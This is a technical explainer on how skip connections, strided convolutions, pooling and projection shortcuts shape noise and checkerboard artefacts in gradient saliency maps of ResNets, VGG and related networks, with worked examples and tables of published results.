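A skip connection lets the gradient bypass a block and all the ReLUs inside it. In untrained networks, this makes the gradients at different inputs far more alike than in a plain network of the same depth, so by that measure skip connections remove noise. There is less evidence from trained networks. In the closest thing to a controlled test, by Mehrpanah and colleagues, skip connections made the maps slightly grainier. No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of skip connections on variation between training runs.

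### Eight routes through three blocks

On the way back through a residual block, the gradient is multiplied by I + J, where J is the Jacobian of the layers inside the block. For three blocks in a row, the product expands into eight terms:

(I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

Each term is a route from the logit back to the input that goes through some blocks and around the others. Each route combines many of the unit-by-unit paths from the path sum. A plain network has only the last route, J₃J₂J₁. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) described the forward pass in the same way in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* and pointed out that each added block doubles the number of routes, so n blocks have 2ⁿ. Where the resolution changes, a projection shortcut (a skip connection with its own small convolution) replaces I.

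Suppose each of three blocks handles a single number, so that its Jacobian is just a slope. The slopes are initially 0.5, −0.4 and 0.3, but then a ReLU in the middle block switches off, which changes that block's slope to 0.

| Route | Middle block on | Middle block off |
|---|---|---|
| Around all three blocks | 1 | 1 |
| Through block 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Through block 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Through block 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
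| Through blocks 1 and 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Through blocks 1 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Through blocks 2 and 3 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Through all three blocks | −0.06 | 0 |
| Sum: gradient with skips | 1.17 | 1.95 |
| Last route alone: gradient without skips | −0.06 | 0 |

The same sums come from multiplying the factors directly: 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.17 and 1.5 × 1 × 1.3 = 1.95.

The gradient keeps its sign and grows by two thirds with skip connections, but disappears without them. As long as every slope J lies between −1 and 1, each factor 1 + J is positive, so switching ReLUs on or off cannot make the gradient with skips negative. Without skips, the gradient changes sign whenever one of its slopes does.

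But the absolute jump is thirteen times as large with skips (0.78 against 0.06), so comparing raw gradient values would suggest that skips make the gradient less stable. The relative change is more useful here because people usually rescale saliency maps before looking at them.

Veit and colleagues similarly removed single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, leaving the skips in place, and tested it on CIFAR-10. Each removal cuts half of the routes through the network. The error changed visibly only when they removed a block that reduces the resolution, and even then the change was modest. Removing any one layer from a plain 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance. These tests concern predictions rather than gradients, but they show the same redundancy in the ResNet.

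### Skips slow the loss of correlation

In plain networks, the gradients at two typical inputs have a correlation of 1/2^L after L layers. Balduzzi and colleagues (2017) extended this theorem to residual networks whose blocks each contain one ReLU layer and one weight matrix.

The proof again counts the active paths that two inputs share, but now the paths have different lengths. A route through k blocks crosses k layers of ReLUs, and each crossing halves the overlap. The route therefore adds 1 to the variance of the gradient and (1/2)^k to the covariance between inputs. With C(L, k) for the number of ways to choose k blocks out of L, the totals are

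variance = Σ C(L, k) = 2^L

covariance = Σ C(L, k) · (1/2)^k = (3/2)^L

correlation = (3/4)^L

The route that skips every block is the same for every input, and routes through only a few blocks are nearly the same. But most routes in a deep network go through about half of the blocks, so the correlation still falls exponentially. A residual network without normalisation loses correlation about as fast as a plain network with 0.4 times as many layers.

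Its gradients also explode, reaching a variance of about 10³⁰ at 100 layers. Dividing the output of every block by √2 would keep the variance at 1, but it would shrink all the routes equally and leave the correlation at (3/4)^L.

Batch normalisation changes the result much more. Balduzzi and colleagues also multiply the output of each block's layers by a constant β before adding it to the skip, a trick that other researchers had introduced to stabilise training. With both changes,

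variance = 1 + β²(L − 1)

covariance = Π (1 + ½ · β² / (1 + β²(l − 1))), for l from 1 to L − 1

They summarise the resulting correlation as order 1/(β√L), and predict correlations of 0.7 for β = 0.1 and 0.1 for β = 1 at 100 layers. The exact expressions give 0.71 and 0.11. The summary formula also gives 0.1 for β = 1, but for β = 0.1 it gives 1.0, a perfect correlation, and impossible values above 1 in shallower networks.

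The formula fails there because it assumes that β²L is large, and for β = 0.1 and 100 layers β²L is only 1. The covariance is roughly the square root of the variance, which suggests a better approximation:

R ≈ 1 / √(1 + β²(L − 1))

This gives 0.71 and 0.10. The next table uses the exact expressions.

| Layers | Plain | Skips only | Skips and batch normalisation, β = 1 | Skips and batch normalisation, β = 0.1 |
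|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.11 | 0.71 |

All of these values are for untrained, fully connected networks and typical pairs of inputs. The "skips only" column may be less reliable than the others because it assumes that two inputs share only a quarter of the units in every layer, which in plain networks holds only with batch normalisation. If the overlap also grows with depth in unnormalised residual networks, (3/4)^L overstates the loss. However, Balduzzi and colleagues report both the growing variance and the exponential decay in their experiments.

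### Why normalisation changes the rate

Skip connections carry a running sum through the network, and each block adds its output to that sum. Without normalisation, a block's output is as large as the sum it receives, so every block doubles the variance. Half of the new total has just passed through another layer of ReLUs, and the correlation falls by a quarter with each block.

With batch normalisation, each block's layers receive the sum rescaled to unit variance, so every block adds 1 to the sum's variance, however large it already is. For β = 1, a block that raises the variance from l to l + 1 multiplies it by 1 + 1/l and the covariance by 1 + 1/(2l). The correlation therefore falls by a quarter in the first such step, by less than 5% in the tenth and by 0.5% in the 99th. Because the losses keep getting smaller, the correlation shrinks like 1/√L instead of exponentially.

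De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, reached the same conclusion while studying why batch normalisation makes very deep networks trainable. At initialisation, batch normalisation shrinks each block's contribution relative to the skip connection by a factor on the order of √L, so the average block mostly passes on its input.

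The position of the normalisation also matters. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) compared positions in untrained stacks of fully connected blocks, the kind found in transformers. If the normalisation comes before the block's layers, the ratio of the block's Jacobian to the identity falls as 1/√l, as in the calculation above. If it comes after the addition, it resets the running sum to unit size after each block, so the ratio stays constant and the Jacobian of the whole network degenerates as quickly as it does with no normalisation. In stacks of 384 blocks, the combined contribution of the routes through exactly one block reached 14 times the size of the identity with normalisation after the addition, compared with 2.4 times with normalisation before the layers.

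Standard ResNets normalise inside the block, before the addition. Everett found that normalising the block's output also prevents the collapse, but that normalisation works on one input at a time rather than on a batch, so the result applies to image networks only by analogy. The original ResNets also apply a ReLU after each addition, so their skip path is not a pure identity and the theorems do not apply to them exactly.

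Correlation can even be made independent of depth. Balduzzi and colleagues show this for a variant of highway networks, which weight the skip by γ₁ and the block's layers by γ₂, with γ₁² + γ₂² = 1. The correlation is then

R = (γ₁² + ½γ₂²)^L

and setting γ₂² = 1/L makes it approach 1/√e, or about 0.61, however deep the network is. The cost is that each block does almost nothing.

Everett finds the same trade-off for the scale β. There are C(L, k) routes through k blocks, each with a size proportional to β^k. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum has a size of about

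√C(L, k) · β^k ≈ (β√L)^k / √(k!)

so depth matters only through β√L, and β = 1/√L cancels its effect. The value of 0.71 in the table is an instance of this, because 0.1 is 1/√100. Everett also notes that many leading language models keep β = 1 anyway, which suggests that blocks with a stronger effect are worth having.

### Short routes dominate in a trained network

Training could undo this by making the long routes more important. Veit and colleagues checked for this in their trained 54-block network. For each length k, they picked k blocks at random, sent the gradient only through the layers of those blocks and only through the skips of the rest, and measured its size at the input, repeating this 1,000 times. The size fell roughly exponentially as k increased.

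More than 95% of the routes through this 110-layer network pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but most of the gradient came from routes only 10 to 34 layers deep, or about 5 to 17 blocks. A saliency map for this network may therefore be about as unstable as one for a much shallower plain network. This is an inference, because Veit and colleagues measured the size of the gradients during training, not whether they agreed between similar images.

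Their calculation also multiplies the number of routes of each length by their average size, which assumes that all the routes point the same way. Routes can cancel, as in the three-block example, where the four routes through the middle block subtract 0.78. If the directions were random, the sum over many routes would grow only with the square root of their number. Correcting for this would shrink the total for medium-length routes the most, because they are by far the most numerous, so the short routes would dominate even more.

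### VGG and ResNet differ in too many ways

The best-known figures for trained networks come from Woerl and colleagues, who in 2023 compared two ResNets with VGG19, a plain network with 19 layers. These are their training-run signal-to-noise ratios for the input gradient and two related methods:

| Method and dataset | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.555 | 0.435 |
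| Input gradient, Imagenette | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| DeepLIFT, CIFAR-10 | 0.453 | 0.628 | 0.554 |
| DeepLIFT, Imagenette | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-10 | 0.816 | 1.593 | 1.373 |
| Grad-CAM, Imagenette | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

VGG19 and ResNet18 have about the same depth, so they are the natural pair to compare. For the input gradient, ResNet18 is steadier on CIFAR-10, but the two tie on Imagenette. For DeepLIFT, each network is steadier on one of the two datasets. ResNet101 has five times as many layers as VGG19 but matches it on CIFAR-10, as one would expect if skip connections offset most of the harm from depth. On Imagenette, ResNet101 does clearly worse than VGG19.

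None of these differences can be attributed to the skip connections, because the networks also differ in other ways. VGG19 always halves the resolution with max pooling, whereas ResNets mostly use strided convolutions. VGG19's head has three fully connected layers instead of one, and its standard form has no batch normalisation. On Imagenette, VGG19 also used softplus, while the residual networks used a different activation function. ResNet18 and ResNet101 both have skip connections, but ResNet18's blocks contain two convolutions and ResNet101's contain three.

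The training recipe can matter more than the choice of architecture. Switching ResNet18 to stochastic gradient descent raised its Imagenette ratio by more than the largest gap between architectures in the input-gradient rows.

### Why skips might get the blame

ResNet saliency maps look noisy, and skip connections are the most conspicuous feature of a ResNet. Skip connections could be blamed for the noise in at least four ways, and the evidence for each is different.

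Skip connections make much deeper networks trainable. When Veit and colleagues wrote, the deepest ResNets had 1,202 layers, while VGG networks had at most 19. Depth lowers the training-run ratio in small networks without skips. If the same holds in ResNets, people who moved from VGG to a deep ResNet would have seen less consistent maps because of the added depth, not the skips. No one has tested whether the effect is as strong when the added layers have skips.

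Networks with skip connections usually also use batch normalisation. This explanation has the most direct support, since Mehrpanah and colleagues found in an ablation that batch normalisation increased the fine detail in the gradient much more than skips did. Batch normalisation can therefore both help and hurt, because in the theory of untrained residual networks it preserves the correlation between inputs, but in trained networks it makes the individual map grainier.

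ResNets also downsample with strided convolutions, including in the projection shortcuts, and these can leave grid patterns in the gradient. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) compared maps from different layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps deteriorated at every change of layer size in ResNet-50 but not in VGG-16. The proposed explanation is that downsampling without pooling creates high-frequency artefacts, and ResNet-50 uses max pooling only after its first layer. The location of the deterioration fits this explanation well, but comparing two architectures can't separate the effect of the stride from the effects of other changes at the same layers.

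The last explanation is the only one that concerns the skip itself. A convolution mixes each gradient value with its neighbours during the backward pass, whereas the identity passes each value back separately. If the later blocks produce a speckled gradient, the skips will therefore preserve the speckles. This is plausible, but skips could also reduce noise by preserving a smooth gradient that a convolution with weights of alternating sign would make rougher. The slight increase in graininess that Mehrpanah and colleagues found is compatible with the explanation but doesn't test it. A direct test could use the sampling procedure of Veit and colleagues to compute separate maps for short and long routes and compare their expected frequencies.

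### Removing the skips at fixed depth

A fair comparison uses networks that differ only in whether they have skips. Balduzzi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with untrained convolutional networks, where the residual versions had a skip around every two convolutions. As depth increased, the input gradients approached white noise much more slowly with skips, and a smaller β slowed this further. At 50 layers with β = 0.1, groups of photographs with similar gradients were still visible in the residual network but not in the plain one.

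The networks with a single number as input gave the same result. Even with 50 layers, the gradient of a residual network with β = 0.1 had an autocorrelation like that of brown noise.

Everett's 2026 ablation looks at a different property, the Jacobian at one input. The measure is the effective rank, calculated from the singular values σₖ, which describe how strongly the Jacobian stretches its input in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

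effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσ

This rank is highest when the Jacobian responds equally in all directions and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. In stacks of 48 untrained blocks, the rank collapsed without skips and declined gradually with a skip around every block. With a skip around every fourth block, it fell across the blocks without skips and recovered at each skip.

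A high effective rank is good here. Balduzzi and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of shattering, but their rank counts how many directions the gradients at *different* inputs span, so the two results agree. Everett did not compute saliency maps, but a collapsed Jacobian should make the maps for all classes look much alike, because each map is the class's vector from the head multiplied by a Jacobian with only a few strong directions.

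Removing skips can also make a trained network less accurate, which complicates the comparison. *ResNet* (2025) describes an 18-layer ResNet that was retrained without skips but with the same depth and structure. The gradients in the early layers became very small, and the accuracy dropped. The size of the gradient matters little for noise, because rescaling the map removes it. The drop in accuracy is a bigger problem, since a worse classifier may have different maps for reasons unrelated to how the gradient travels. Everett saw an extreme loss of accuracy in networks that normalise after the addition. Where the effective rank had fallen to 1–2% of its maximum before training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended up near chance.

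The ablation by Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore comes closest to the evidence needed. They note that their result seems to conflict with the 2017 finding that skip connections reduce gradient noise, and suggest that future research reconcile the two. As with depth, the findings may be compatible, because skip connections could make the map change less from one image to the next and still leave each map a little grainier.

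### Long skips in encoder-decoder networks

Some networks have skips that span many blocks. An encoder-decoder network such as a U-Net shrinks an image to a small set of features and then enlarges them again, for example to label every pixel. Long skips carry the early, high-resolution features to the later layers. The gradient of an output pixel can return to the input through the low-resolution middle of the network or across a long skip at close to full resolution. Long skips should therefore add fine detail to the saliency map, but the published ablations don't measure this.

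*Image Restoration Using Very Deep Convolutional Encoder-Decoder Networks with Symmetric Skip Connections* (2016) credits long skips with passing image detail forward and gradient backward. Its 20- and 30-layer networks reached a lower training loss with skips than without. The loss alone can't show which benefit was responsible.

*Let The Pixels Through* (2026) separates the forward and backward roles of long skip connections in a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. It compares two versions with the same long skips. In one version, the skips still carried information forward, but gradients could not return through them during training. The comparison suggested that the backward route was unnecessary in this setting, and that long skips mainly bring information from the input to the deeper layers.

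*AI4Plasma I* (2026) tested a U-Net that predicts the state of a plasma, with 25, 200 and 780 training examples. Removing the skip connections increased the error in all three cases, across several regions of the plasma and not just at sharp boundaries. A model can predict better with skip connections and still have noisier input gradients, so these results don't show whether skip connections make saliency maps more or less noisy.

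To partly answer this question, one could block the gradient at a trained network's skip connections while computing the saliency map, leaving the forward pass unchanged. Subtracting the resulting map from the ordinary one would show what the paths through the skips contribute. Because the network itself stays the same, a loss of accuracy couldn't distort the comparison. The same procedure works for the short skips in a ResNet. It would show whether the noise in an existing map comes through the skips, but not what the map of a network trained without them would look like.

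## How do strides, pooling and downsampling shortcuts leave grid patterns?

Layers that shrink the image use some positions of their input more than others, and those positions tend to receive more gradient in the backward pass. Because the layer repeats the same step across the whole image, the gradient contains a regular grid unrelated to the image's content. A single linear layer can produce this grid, whereas shattering requires both depth and nonlinearity.

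### Unequal shares in a strided convolution

A convolution with a stride of 2 centres its filter on every other position. In the backward pass, each output position passes its gradient to all the input positions under its filter, multiplied by the matching weights, and the contributions add up where filters overlap. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that this is a transposed convolution, which many image generators use to enlarge images. This operation can leave checkerboard patterns in gradients as well as in generated images.

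With a 3 by 3 filter, neighbouring filters overlap by one position. Along a row, a position under the centre of a filter lies under that filter only, while a position between two centres lies under the edges of both. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so each pixel receives 1, 2 or 4 weights:

```
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
1 2 1 2
2 4 2 4
```

If all nine weights are equal and the gradient from above is uniform, the brightest pixels receive four times as much gradient as the darkest. Real filters have weights of both signs, which partly cancel. For independent random weights with mean zero, the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the ratio is only about two. Larger filters also spread the gradient more evenly. For example, the first layer of a ResNet has 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2, so each pixel receives gradient through 9, 12 or 16 weights.

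The counts are equal if the filter size is a multiple of the stride, but the gradient can still be uneven. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues apply this 2 by 2 filter with a stride of 2 to an image of 16 by 16 ones:

```
1  1
1 -1
```

Every pixel lies under exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output repeats the filter across the input, with −1 at every fourth pixel and 1 everywhere else. A map of gradient magnitudes would not show this grid, but it would show one if the last weight were 0.5 instead of −1.

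To see whether a filter leaves a grid, one can sort its weights into four groups, according to whether they multiply even or odd rows and even or odd columns. A uniform gradient from above stays uniform only if the four groups have equal sums. For example, this filter passes the test, because each group adds up to 4:

```
1 2 1
2 4 2
1 2 1
```

Convolving a 2 by 2 block of ones with itself also gives this filter. In *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020) require filters of this kind, made by convolving a block of equal weights with some other filter, and argue that training is unlikely to find this structure exactly. Odena and colleagues likewise found that image generators did not easily learn weights that avoid the checkerboard pattern, even when the filter size was a multiple of the stride.

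Their most direct evidence about gradients comes from generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns from the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image, which is closely related to the input gradient of a classifier. When the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, the generated images had strong artefacts that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary first layer, the artefacts were very mild.

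Patterns from several strided layers can also compound. ResNet-50 halves the resolution five times, from 224 by 224 pixels to 7 by 7, so its downsampling layers can leave patterns that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The ordinary convolutions in between dampen some of these patterns, but Odena and colleagues found that artefacts often remain.

### The projection shortcut skips three positions in four

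Where the resolution changes, the projection shortcut in most ResNets is a 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2. For a matrix of weights W that mixes the channels, the two passes are

forward: y(i, j) = W · x(2i, 2j)

backward: ∇x(2i, 2j) = Wᵀ · ∇y(i, j), and zero at all other positions

Three quarters of the positions get no gradient through the shortcut, whatever its weights are. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, describe this as the extreme case of noise from strides. A larger filter could learn to blur its input before skipping positions, but as *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020) explains, a 1 by 1 filter cannot, because it covers only one position.

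ResNet-50 has three of these shortcuts in succession, which reduce the feature map from 56 by 56 positions to 7 by 7. A gradient that returns only through shortcuts therefore reaches 49 of the 3,136 positions, or 1/64. The max-pooling layer and the 7 by 7 convolution then spread each value over at most 11 by 11 pixels. These patches are centered 32 pixels apart, so the shortcut-only path reaches at most about a tenth of the image's pixels.

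The layers inside the parallel block may fill in the missing positions, depending on where the block has its stride, which varies between versions of ResNet-50. According to the *ResNet* page of torchvision, a widely used software library, the original design has the stride in the block's first 1 by 1 convolution, while torchvision moves it to the 3 by 3 convolution. In the source code of Keras, another library, ResNet50 follows the original design, but ResNet50V2, a later variant, has the stride in the 3 by 3 convolution.

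| Version | Strided layer on the shortcut | Strided layer in the block | Positions that get no gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original and Keras | 1 by 1 convolution | 1 by 1 convolution | three quarters |
| ResNet-50, torchvision | 1 by 1 convolution | 3 by 3 convolution | none |
| ResNet50V2, Keras | 1 by 1 max-pooling | 3 by 3 convolution | none |

In the original design, the block and the shortcut both use the same quarter of the positions. The other three quarters have no effect on the output, so their gradient is exactly zero. During backpropagation, 3 by 3 convolutions in earlier layers spread the gradient into these positions, but the skip connections around them pass the zeros back unchanged.

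In the other two versions, every position gets some gradient, but the amounts remain unequal. The shortcut takes its input from the positions under the centre of each 3 by 3 filter, which receive only one weight from the block. It could therefore even out the grid or reverse it, depending on how strong its gradient is compared with the block's.

Herdt and colleagues show the effect of strides in untrained networks. They took the features that a 34-layer ResNet computes from a photograph, then used gradient descent to find an image with the same features. The resulting image was noisier with the regular network than with a version that downsamples by bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values. Since neither network was trained, training cannot have caused this noise.

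The same study found that a strided network can be unreliable for measuring such noise. The researchers reconstructed animal photographs from an early layer of a trained ResNet50, using either plain gradient descent or an image generator, and compared the features of the original and the reconstruction in a separate test network. With ResNet34 as the test network, gradient descent scored higher than the generator, with a cosine similarity of 0.974 against 0.954. With VGG19, which uses max-pooling instead of strides, gradient descent scored lower, at 0.722 against 0.801. Two strided networks sample the image on similar grids, so a reconstruction that fits one network's grid may also closely match the original's features in the other.

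### One winner or equal shares

Max-pooling and average-pooling shrink the image by the same amount but divide the gradient very differently. Suppose that a pooling layer turns each 2 by 2 patch of a channel into one number, and that the gradient from above is 1 for every patch:

```
activations        max-pooling    average-pooling
0.3 0.9 0.1 0.2    0 1 0 0        0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25
0.5 0.2 0.7 0.4    0 0 1 0        0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25
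0.8 0.1 0.3 0.6    1 0 0 1        0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25
0.4 0.6 0.5 0.2    0 0 0 0        0.25 0.25 0.25 0.25
```

Max-pooling leaves three quarters of the positions without gradient, just as the projection shortcut does. But the positions that receive gradient depend on the image and differ between channels, so the pattern is irregular. Odena and colleagues saw both regular and irregular patterns in images optimised with a network's gradient, and attributed the irregular ones to max-pooling. Average-pooling leaves no gaps because it gives every position in a 2 by 2 square the same gradient. The result looks blocky if the gradient from the layer above varies between squares.

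*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) separates max-pooling into two steps. The layer first takes the maximum over a patch at every position, then keeps only every second result. The paper's example is the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling it in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one position first gives 1, 1, 1, 1. The proposed fix, BlurPool, blurs the maxima before discarding every second one. Average-pooling already works this way, with a blur that weights all positions in the patch equally.

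In the backward pass, BlurPool spreads each gradient value over neighbouring positions before max pooling passes it to the largest input in its window. This should remove much of the regular grid, but the irregular pattern created by passing gradients only to the largest inputs can remain.

Kim and colleagues suggest a fix for that part, which they use to smooth the maps from their RectGrad method. In the backward pass through max-pooling, they divide the gradient in proportion to the activations instead of giving all of it to the position with the largest one. In the top left patch of the example, the four positions would receive shares of 0.16, 0.47, 0.26 and 0.11. These shares change gradually with the activations, so the map no longer jumps when a different position becomes the largest. However, the result is no longer the derivative of the logit.

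### Where high frequencies enter ResNet50V2 and VGG16

In 2024, Muzellec and colleagues traced these patterns through whole networks by computing the gradient's power/frequency slope at each layer, from the logit back to the input. The slope is closer to zero when the gradient is grainier. They tested trained and untrained versions of ResNet50V2 and VGG16, and versions with average-pooling.

In ResNet50V2, high-frequency power jumped wherever the resolution changed and stayed about level in between. The untrained network followed a similar curve, so the cause is probably the architecture rather than training. With average pooling, high-frequency power was lower throughout, although some remained at the highest frequencies. Muzellec and colleagues think this remainder may come from strides.

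VGG16 also had jumps in high-frequency power at its max-pooling layers, but the convolutions between them smoothed the gradient again. Average-pooling avoided the jumps and left less high-frequency power than the convolutions did.

The jumps alone are weaker evidence than they look, because the slope depends on the size of the map and every jump occurs where the resolution changes. Muzellec and colleagues warn against comparing slopes across such a change. The difference between max-pooling and average-pooling is more convincing because it comes from comparing two networks at the same layer, which avoids this problem.

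Muzellec and colleagues conclude that max-pooling is a primary source of high-frequency artefacts, but for ResNet50V2 "max-pooling" is probably the wrong name for the cause. In the Keras version, the max-pooling layers between the stages lie on the shortcuts and have a 1 by 1 window, so they compare no values and only discard three out of every four positions. The block parallel to each of these shortcuts shrinks its input with a strided 3 by 3 convolution. Only one layer, a 3 by 3 max-pooling layer near the input, takes a maximum over several positions.

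If Muzellec and colleagues used this version, as their name for the network suggests, the jumps between stages come from skipping positions on the shortcut, from the strided convolution in the block, or from both. We can't tell which from their switch to average-pooling, because it also replaced the strided convolutions. The switch must also have enlarged the pooling window, since averaging over a 1 by 1 window would have changed nothing. The improvement in ResNet50V2 is therefore evidence for averaging before skipping positions, but provides little evidence about max-pooling.

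VGG16 is a better test of max-pooling, because its pooling layers do select between positions and it has no strided convolutions. Even there, skipping positions seems to matter. When Muzellec and colleagues reduced the stride of the max-pooling layers to 1, the layers still took the maximum in each window but skipped no positions, and they added less high-frequency power. Increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference. These tests also changed the size of the maps that later layers received, so they don't isolate the backward pass.

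The difference between the two networks could explain an apparent conflict with the 2020 comparison of ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in which maps deteriorated at changes of layer size only in the ResNet. The convolutions in VGG-16 may repair enough of the damage from each pooling layer that it isn't noticeable in the finished maps, while the ResNet's skip connections may carry the damage back to the input. This would fit the idea that skips preserve speckles. But the skips may not be responsible, because two of the three convolutions in each ResNet-50 block are 1 by 1 and can't smooth across positions.

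*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does not make this distinction. It still names pooling as the likely reason gradient methods do poorly on convolutional networks, and it adopts FORGrad, the low-pass filter that Muzellec and colleagues proposed as a remedy. For ResNets, the explanation should also include strided convolutions and downsampling shortcuts.

### Removing the grid from a trained network

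In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt and colleagues tested three ways to remove the grid. All three leave the first strided layer unchanged because the maps are for hidden layers after it.

The backward hook changes the gradient but not the network's predictions, so the resulting map is no longer the exact gradient. At each strided convolution, the hook makes four copies of the returning gradient, shifts three of them by one position (down, sideways, or both), and averages all four. With the 2 by 2 filter above, each average covers three values of 1 and one of −1, so the gradient becomes 0.5 everywhere. With the 3 by 3 filter of equal weights, it becomes 2.25 everywhere.

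The forward hook shifts the layer's input in the same four ways, runs the convolution on each copy and averages the outputs. Because a convolution is linear, this is the same as averaging each 2 by 2 patch of the input before the strided convolution. The resulting gradient is exact for this modified network, whose predictions differ from the original network's.

The bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary 3 by 3 convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them. Herdt and colleagues trained each replacement for ten epochs to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced and kept the rest of the network frozen.

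All three methods lowered the total variation of the gradient maps, averaged over hidden layers:

| Network | Bilinear surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | −11.1% | −18.7% | −21.5% |
| ResNet50 | −8.2% | −13.2% | −16.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | −14.1% | −18.7% | −20.7% |
| ResNet18, trained on tumour images | −16.9% | −27.2% | −28.7% |
| Average | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |

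The reductions for DeepLIFT were slightly smaller, at 10.5%, 13.9% and 17.2% on average. Most of the total variation therefore remained. Some of it must reflect real edges in the maps, but noise from other sources could also account for much of it.

The forward hook produced the smoothest maps but damaged the networks, as the accuracies on ImageNet show:

| Network | Original | Forward hook | Bilinear surrogate |
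|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 53.25% | 73.12% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 73.00% | 76.05% |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 57.89% | 56.10% | 57.86% |

The surrogate's individual predictions also stayed close to the original's. For ResNet34, the probability of the correct class changed by an average of 0.024. This matters because a saliency map of the surrogate is useful only if it also explains the original network.

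Faithfulness is harder to judge. These are the changes in the DeepLIFT scores relative to the original network, averaged over the ImageNet models and their hidden layers:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The percentages make the surrogate's deletion score look worse than it is, because deletion scores are small. For ResNet50, the best insertion score at any layer was 0.706 and the best deletion score was 0.044. For scores of about this size, the surrogate gains about 0.015 on insertion and loses about 0.005 on deletion, so insertion minus deletion would rise slightly. It would stay about the same with the backward hook and clearly fall with the forward hook. These estimates are rough because the scores vary from layer to layer.

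Part of the grid may accurately reflect the original network. When Herdt and colleagues replaced all of ResNet34's weights with random ones, the maps still had slightly better deletion scores than random noise, which suggests that the architecture alone makes some positions more important.

For hidden layers, they recommend trying the backward hook first, because it needs no training, and building a surrogate if the maps turn out to be useful. At the input of ResNet34, the DeepLIFT maps looked smooth with and without the repairs, and the strong checkerboard appeared only deeper in the network. In the networks for tumour images, the maps at the input were noisy but had no obvious grid. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the noise in an ordinary saliency map comes from strides.

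### Training with smoother downsampling

The forward hook may have reduced accuracy because the networks had never trained with the extra averaging. Kinoshita and Kiya built the same averaging into networks from the start by placing a fixed smooth layer, whose weights never change, before each strided convolution. The simplest version averages each 2 by 2 patch. Convolving this filter with itself gives smoother versions, starting with the 3 by 3 filter that passed the grid test.

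In one test on a small trained network, a uniform gradient sent back through a strided layer developed a checkerboard pattern, and adding the fixed layer removed it. The fixed layer guarantees a checkerboard-free result only when the incoming gradient is uniform. If that gradient is already speckled, some of the speckles will remain.

Accuracy improved in all four networks they trained on CIFAR-10, including from 81.2% to 86.2% for ResNet-18 and from 85.2% to 86.3% for ResNet-101. They trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of showing the network altered copies of each image, so the gains might be smaller with it. They attribute the improvement to cleaner gradients during training, but averaging also changes the forward pass and could help by making the network less sensitive to small shifts of the image.

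*Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports a similar benefit from blurring only the strided skip connections. On Meta-Dataset, ten image datasets used to test how well models learn new classes from few examples, a 3 by 3 blur raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.3% on ImageNet and from 72.4% to 78.7% on bird species. It made almost no difference on handwritten characters. Blurring these connections doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, but these figures don't show whether it makes saliency maps smoother.

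The closest measurements of explanation maps come from *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025). A B-cos layer's output shrinks when its input is poorly aligned with its weights. For any one image, a network of these layers acts as a single matrix, and multiplying the matrix's entries by the pixel values gives a map of each pixel's contribution to the class score. Strides leave a visible grid in these maps too.

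Arya and colleagues replaced each strided convolution with an ordinary one and a separate downsampling step. That step was either BlurPool or ASAP, which removes the frequencies that the smaller map can't represent. They trained each version 15 times and compared the maps with boxes that doctors had drawn around signs of disease. The results for ResNet50 on pneumonia X-rays point in opposite directions:

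| Downsampling | Overlap with boxes | Share of positive contributions inside boxes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided convolution | 4.7% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| BlurPool | 10.6% | 20.1% | 79.2% |
| ASAP | 9.6% | 21.1% | 79.9% |

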